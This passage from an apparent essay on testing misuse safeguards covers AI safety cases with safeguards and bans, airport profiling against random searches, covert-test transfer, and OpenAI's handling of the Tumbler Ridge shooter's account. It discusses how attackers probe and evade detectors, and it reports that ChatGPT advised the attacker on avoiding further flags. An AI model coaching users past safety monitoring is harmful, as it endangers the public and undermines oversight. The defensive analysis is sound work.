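The assistant's contribution, measured as the difference from the last row, is 4.4 successes a year without safeguards, 2.5 with safeguards but no bans, and 0.6 with both. Adding bans cuts the contribution by about three quarters, although they stop nobody outright, because they take up more time than many attackers are willing to spend.

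Developers need to respond quickly because someone may publish an attack that removes the delay overnight. In one simulation, Clymer and colleagues let the safeguards collapse completely and found that risk crossed the limit about three months later, since novices still needed time to use the assistant. A developer that always repairs its safeguards or restricts access within one month would therefore stay below the limit. Both periods come from example settings. A month would be far too slow if an attacker could do the damage in a few days or with a few requests, and they leave that case open.

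Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable 5 shows that a developer can withdraw a model quickly, though in this case it took a government order. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026. On June 12 the US government barred non-citizens from using it because of a jailbreak in the cyber domain, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. It restored access on July 1 after the problem had been dealt with. When FAR.AI tested the model two weeks later, it found no universal jailbreak.

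The safety case relies on assumptions that Clymer and colleagues call partly false, though they think a developer can make all of them err on the side of caution. One is that attempts are independent and spread evenly over the year. But a published attack helps all attackers at once, and the publicity may attract people who would not otherwise have tried. Another is that the assistant affects risk only by saving attackers time. Experts also guess the number of attackers and how long they persist, and the result is sensitive to these guesses. If half the attackers gave up every 60 days instead of every 30, the example with safeguards and bans would produce 3.5 successes a year instead of 1.3.

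The comparison with "no assistant at all" is also difficult because other companies' models would still be available. If one of them had weak safeguards, attackers could already succeed quickly, and a second poorly guarded model would appear to add little risk. Every developer could then argue that its own contribution was small while the total risk stayed high. The argument therefore has to include a limit on total risk as well as on each model's share of it.

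### Who gets searched, and why some checks should be random

Airports faced adaptive attackers long before AI companies did. In the late 1990s, American airlines began using a computer profile to choose which passengers' bags to search more thoroughly. In 2002, two MIT students, Samidh Chakrabarti and Aaron Strauss, argued in the paper *Carnival Booth* that profiling made the system less secure than random searches would. Passengers can see whether they have been selected, so a group can send its members on harmless trips, learn which ones the profile selects, and use someone it doesn't select for the attack.

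In an invented example, an airport can search 10% of passengers, and a profile would select half of all would-be attackers. If the airport chooses half of its searches at random, it has to narrow the profile, which then selects only 35% of would-be attackers. The example assumes that the profile treats each member of a group independently.

| How the airport chooses whom to search | Chance of a search if the attacker doesn't probe | Chance of a search if a group of five probes first |
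|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 50% | 3% |
| Half profile, half random | 38% | 5.5% |
| Random only | 10% | 10% |

Profiling works far better than random searches against attackers who don't probe the system, but worse against those who do. We would need data to know which kind is more common, and probing is risky because each trip gives the authorities another chance to notice the group. But attackers can't learn to avoid a random search the way they can a profile. Searching some people at random gives everyone, including those with clean records, a minimum chance of being searched, so combining the two methods is a reasonable compromise when an operator doesn't know its attackers.

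An AI service can't copy this directly with human reviewers. If they read one conversation in 10,000 at random, the chance that they read any of an attacker's 50 conversations is only 0.5%. Random checks by software are more promising. Suppose a slower, more thorough model examines a random 5% of conversations and recognises 80% of the harmful ones among them, adding a 4% chance of a ban to each try. For the attacker in the earlier example, the chance of success before a ban falls only from 17% to 12.5%. For an attacker who has learned never to trigger the ordinary detectors, and could otherwise keep trying forever, it falls from near certainty to 2 / (2 + 4), or 33%. The benefit will be smaller if the thorough model tends to miss the same attacks as the ordinary detectors.

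## Judging whether test results carry over to real attacks

Transfer is the degree to which a covert test's result holds for real attacks. It can be poor even if the testers kept the test secret, planted enough cases and recorded every outcome. A tester can judge transfer by comparing the test with a plausible attack on four points: the item, the attacker, the operator's staff, and the outcome that counts as a success.

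### Four differences to check

| Point | Difference between test and attack | Measured miss rate is probably |
|---|---|---|
| Item | The imitation lacks something the detector looks for | Too high |
| Item | Staff recognise the imitation | Too low |
| Attacker | The tester has inside knowledge and nothing to fear | Too high |
| Attacker | The tester is less skilled or less persistent than the attacker | Too low |
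| Operator | Staff expect a test | Too low |
| Outcome | The test counts a detection as a success, whatever staff do next | Too low |

Unlike a tester, an attacker risks prison and may therefore hurry, sweat or turn back. This difference affects only the layers that observe the person, because a gun looks the same on an X-ray whoever packed the bag. A real user of an AI service may reveal an intention gradually over months, which a tester with a two-week script can't reproduce.

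Warnings can distort test results by making staff more careful, as GAO's findings at airports suggest, but scoring only detection can distort them more. Suppose a test of an AI service records a miss rate of 20%. If reviewers recognised 10% of the planted cases as tests and caught all of them, they caught only 78% of the rest. If they took the right action in three quarters of the cases they caught, they would handle 58% of real cases correctly and mishandle 42%, about twice the recorded miss rate.

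A tester can't assume that errors in opposite directions will cancel out. It is safer to publish the measured rate with a note on each of the four points, giving the direction of the likely error and, if possible, its size.

### Are testers better than real attackers?

TSA has defended its poor test results by pointing to the skill of its testers. In 2013 John Pistole, then head of the agency, told Congress that the testers know its procedures exactly and can hide items in ways that even the best terrorists could not. If so, screeners would miss ordinary attackers less often than the tests suggest.

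John Roth, the inspector general whose teams tested the checkpoints in 2015, directly answered Pistole's argument when he told Congress that November that the testers were auditors from his office with no special knowledge or training. Pistole seems to have meant TSA's own testers, so he could have been right about their results even if his argument doesn't apply to Roth's.

Some covert tests require hardly any skill. GAO's investigators got a knife into 30 VA facilities by carrying it in a backpack. Tests that use experts can overstate how often a typical attacker would succeed, but they still show that a skilled one would get through. Suppose a checkpoint misses 90% of items that experts hide and 40% of those that other people hide. If one attacker in ten is an expert, the average miss rate is 45%, half of what a test with expert testers would show. But an operator that worries mainly about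 organised groups should plan for 90%.

An operator can check whether testers' inside knowledge explains the filters' misses by using two groups, one with that knowledge and one with only what the public can find out. If the true miss rates are 90% for the first group and 60% for the second, about 32 attempts by each group give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the two groups do about equally well in a test large enough to reveal a difference, inside knowledge doesn't explain the misses.

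### How well projected images predict covert tests

Airports have the best data on whether one kind of test predicts another. Threat image projection (TIP) is software that inserts X-ray images of weapons and bombs into images of real passengers' bags. When a screener presses a button to report a suspected threat, the software immediately shows whether the bag contained a projected item. It also records each hit and miss. European Union rules require extra training for screeners whose TIP hit rate falls below a minimum.

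In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues compared TIP hit rates with covert test results at a European airport. They analysed about 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners over four years, and the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to take real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. For each covert test, they calculated the screener's TIP hit rate over the six months before and after it.

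Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests. An increase of one standard deviation in a screener's TIP hit rate multiplied the odds of finding the item by nearly 1.5, so a screener one standard deviation above average would find roughly 85% of the items and one the same distance below would find roughly 72%. TIP therefore helps to distinguish better screeners from worse ones, though many good screeners will fail a covert test and many poor ones will pass.

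The difficulty of the test, which the airport's quality control team graded by complexity, mattered far more. The model's coefficients imply that an average screener looking for a gun under baseline conditions would find it in 82% of tests at the lowest grade, 61% at the middle grade and 35% at the highest. The team reviewed the difficulty again after each test, when it could know the result, so hindsight may have widened these gaps. Even so, the same screeners could plausibly miss 20% or 60% of test items, depending on how well the testers hid them.

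TIP hit rates were higher than covert test hit rates, so Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener with a TIP hit rate of 90% to find 90% of real threats. They also had no usable false alarm rates. A screener who flags bags freely would do well on both tests, so part of the link between the two hit rates may reflect readiness to flag instead of ability. Because the study only compares one kind of test with another, it can't show how well either predicts what happens in a real attack.

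### How many cases it takes to judge one person

Operators also use test results to judge individual reviewers, which requires a reliable score. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from chance. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how it grows when a test with reliability r becomes k times longer:

new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

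Buser and colleagues found that this formula fitted the TIP data well. In the first half-year, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score has consequences for an individual. Reaching 0.9 took about 360 images.

By the last half-year, it took 189 images to reach 0.7 and 728 to reach 0.9, more than any screener had seen in those six months. The average hit rate had risen, so screeners differed less and the test had become worse at telling them apart. Buser and colleagues couldn't determine whether screeners had improved or had become familiar with the images. They advise airports to replace easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

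Covert tests are far too rare to rank individual screeners. The screeners in this study averaged two or three each in four years. If one covert test reveals as much about a screener as one projected image did in the first half-year, a score from so few tests has a reliability of about 0.06. Even if TIP and covert tests measured the same ability, the correlation between screeners' scores on the two would be only about 0.24. This may be why earlier research was inconclusive. Mitroff and two colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 in one data set and none in another, according to Buser and colleagues.

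### When the test looks like a test

TIP overstates screeners' performance, probably in part because some of its images look unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 airport screeners rate 600 TIP images from their own airport, with at least 12 screeners rating each image.

After a correction for the extra missed images in the sample, the screeners considered 34% of the images unrealistic. In 24% they saw an artefact, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe or lay at an odd angle to everything else in the bag. In 26% they saw a scenario that no attacker would choose, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Many images had both faults. The screeners considered far more images unrealistic when the software projected the item onto loose objects in a tray (65%) than onto a bag (8%).

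The airport's average TIP hit rate was 88%. If screeners had found every item in the unrealistic images, they would have found only 82% in the realistic ones, a miss rate of 18% instead of 12%. The true effect of these faults is probably smaller, because screeners will have missed some of the unrealistic images too. However, the raters could report only the faults they consciously noticed, and they may have overlooked some because they rarely see a real bomb.

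An AI company could run a similar check on planted conversations by mixing 50 of them with 50 real harmful ones and asking reviewers who are not taking part in the covert test to pick out the planted ones. A reviewer who is guessing has a less than 5% chance of sorting 59 or more of the 100 correctly. If several reviewers score that high, the company should ask what made the planted conversations recognizable and rewrite them.

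### A real case: Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the company's decisions in a letter to Canada's AI minister a little over two weeks after the attack. In June 2025, an automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police because the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

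The decision was apparently controversial within the company. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* relays a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees discussed the account and some urged senior managers to contact the police. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities.

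A covert test that reproduced this case could have had very different results, depending on what it counted as a success.

| What counts as a success | Result |
|---|---|
| An automated system flags the account | Success |
| A person reviews it | Success |
| The company bans it | Success |
| The company tells the police | Failure |
| The company finds the user's second account without outside information | Failure |

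A test that scored only detection would have recorded a success, and so would one that scored bans. A test of referrals might have too, if it had defined the right decision by the company's own threshold at the time, because covert tests can show whether staff follow a rule but not whether the rule is a good one.

#### The second account

OpenAI already had a system for finding banned users who return, but O'Leary writes that the company discovered the attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public, and then shared it with the police. In the letter, O'Leary doesn't say when the attacker opened the account or why the system didn't recognise the user.

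Mark Follman, a journalist at Mother Jones, says he has reviewed significant parts of both accounts. His article describes extensive violent content and reports that the chatbot advised the attacker on avoiding further flags. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) notes that the article doesn't describe its sources. Follman says in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) that OpenAI declined to answer his questions, including whether its systems ever flagged the second account.

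Whether the failure was in detection or came later, in the review or the decision, depends on whether any system flagged the account. OpenAI is trying to keep thousands of the attacker's messages from being released, McIntyre reports, which makes it harder for outsiders to find out.

#### What OpenAI changed

Some changes came before the attack. O'Leary writes that OpenAI had consulted mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts several months earlier and made its referral criteria more flexible. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it found that account today. After the attack, OpenAI also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems.

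These changes address the failures in the table, but OpenAI's statement about the June account is weak evidence that they work, because OpenAI already knew the outcome when it made the statement. Covert tests with new, ambiguous cases would be much more informative, as long as the reviewers don't know which outcome the testers consider right.

The wording of the threshold deserves a separate test. Eight months passed between the ban and the attack, so a reviewer who took "imminent" literally could have reached the same decision even if their suspicion was correct. In April OpenAI still described its standard as "an imminent and credible risk", although with flexible criteria. Testers could plant two versions of a case, one with a plan for next week and one for next year, and see whether reviewers treat them differently.

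#### Was the threshold too high?

OpenAI's main argument for a high threshold is privacy. In its letter, the company describes referrals as difficult decisions that must balance public safety against the privacy of users, most of whom use ChatGPT responsibly. In court, it argues that it had no legal duty to warn the police. One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, compares OpenAI to psychotherapists, who under California law must protect people their patients threaten. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

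OpenAI's critics argue that the company had the warning and should have acted on it. Chief executive Sam Altman apologised in April for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). The province's attorney general wants strict, mandatory regulation, and *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that she has asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticises OpenAI for revealing so little about how its violence-prevention system works.

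The two sides partly disagree about how to weigh missed attacks against false reports. Let p be the chance that a user will attack, a the chance that a report prevents the attack, H the harm of an attack and F the harm of reporting a harmless user. Reporting does more good than harm when

p × a × H > (1 − p) × F

If an attack is 10,000 times as bad as a false report, and one report in ten about a real attacker prevents the attack, reporting is worthwhile once p exceeds about 0.1%. At that threshold, the company would report about 1,000 harmless users for each attacker, and 10,000 reports would prevent about one attack. Reporting might still be right, but so many reports could overwhelm the police and lower a. They might also discourage people in distress from talking about violent thoughts.

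Nobody can know whether a police visit in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. The critics' case doesn't require that certainty, because even a modest chance of preventing such great harm can justify a report. But hindsight makes the attack look more likely than it was, since the reviewers had to judge this account alongside others whose users never attacked anyone.

A company can measure this trade-off in its tests. People from outside the review team, including some from outside the company, should decide before each test what the right action is. The planted cases should include some just above the threshold, some just below it, and some harmless ones, such as a crime writer's research. Testers can then report the share of dangerous cases that staff failed to refer and the share of harmless ones they referred.

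### People who never try

A covert test measures what happens to attackers who make an attempt. The number of successful attacks also depends on deterrence:

successful attacks = would-be attackers × share who try × miss rate

Suppose 100 people want to take a weapon through a checkpoint. If one checkpoint misses half of all weapons but deters 60 people, 20 get through. If a second checkpoint misses only 30% but deters nobody, 30 get through. The second would score better in covert tests, although the first prevents more attacks.

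Deterrence depends on what people believe about a filter, which may have little to do with its miss rate. A visible guard may deter people even if the guard is not good at finding knives, and news of a 95% miss rate may embolden attackers. Deterrence also depends on the consequences of being caught. Someone caught with a gun at an airport may go to prison, while a banned AI user may lose only an account and can try to open another. An attacker who expects to die may not fear punishment but may still fear being stopped beforehand. Some of the people a filter deters will try elsewhere, so harm can fall by less than attempts to get past the filter do.

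Covert tests can help an operator estimate deterrence indirectly. Suppose a company announces that it reports violent threats to the police, and the number of threats it detects falls from 100 to 60 a month. Either users are making fewer threats, or they are hiding them better. If the filter still catches the same share of planted threats, it is more likely that users are making fewer. But if users have changed how they word threats and the testers haven't updated the planted ones to match, the company will mistake concealment for deterrence.

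### Why real attacks rarely settle the matter

There are seldom enough confirmed attacks to check a test's miss rate against the miss rate for real attacks. If a filter faced five real attacks and missed two, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate would run from 12% to 77%, a range consistent with almost any test result.

Confirmed attacks are also an unrepresentative sample, because shootings become public while a successful fraud may never be discovered. The Tumbler Ridge case is known because it ended in a shooting. It shows that a filter can detect a user and still fail to prevent an attack, but not how often this happens.

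Attacks that a filter prevents are even harder to count. OpenAI says its police referrals are disrupting violent plots, and Rijo notes that it supports this with links to two news reports. One concerns a man in Brazil who was accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. A trial may establish what the man wrote and intended, but nobody can observe what he would have done without the arrest.

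### What developers' misuse reports can add

AI developers publish case studies of the misuse they find. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write more engaging and natural messages. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI also banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement and to influence operations, including a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. The people behind several accounts combined ChatGPT with other tools, such as social media accounts.

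These reports help testers make planted cases more realistic. Real operations may use a chatbot for one ordinary step, such as polishing a message, and do the rest elsewhere. A test that plants only openly harmful requests would leave out this kind of misuse and probably underestimate the miss rate. But scenarios from the reports are also biased, because they reproduce misuse the developer has already detected. A filter should do better on them than on misuse the developer has never found.

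The published cases can't provide a miss rate because they include only detected misuse. The federal guards' 750,000 finds have the same limitation, and so will OpenAI's promised safety report if it contains only anonymised examples and counts of what the company found.

Outside discoveries can fill part of the gap through a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose a developer has found 80 harmful operations, and journalists, police and other companies have independently found 50. If 20 operations are on both lists, the developer found 40% of the outsiders' cases, which suggests that it finds about 40% of all operations. Its 80 cases would then imply a total of about 200 operations, with about 90 on neither list.

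This estimate is probably too optimistic, and the true hit rate may be below 40%. Careless operations are easier for both the developer and outsiders to find, so their lists will overlap more than they would by chance, just as two layers of a filter tend to miss the same attacks. The method also fails if the developer found some of its cases through tips from the same outsiders. Misuse reports would be much more useful if they included how each case was found and whether the developer's own systems had already flagged it.

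OpenAI could begin with cases it already has. Its transparency page lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in the first half of 2026. The company could publish how many of those users its systems had flagged before the request arrived. Some requests may concern suicides, kidnappings or victims, so it would have to count those separately. Even if all 28 concerned attackers and the systems had flagged 14 of them, the confidence interval for the hit rate would be 33 to 67%, though adding requests from later periods would narrow it.
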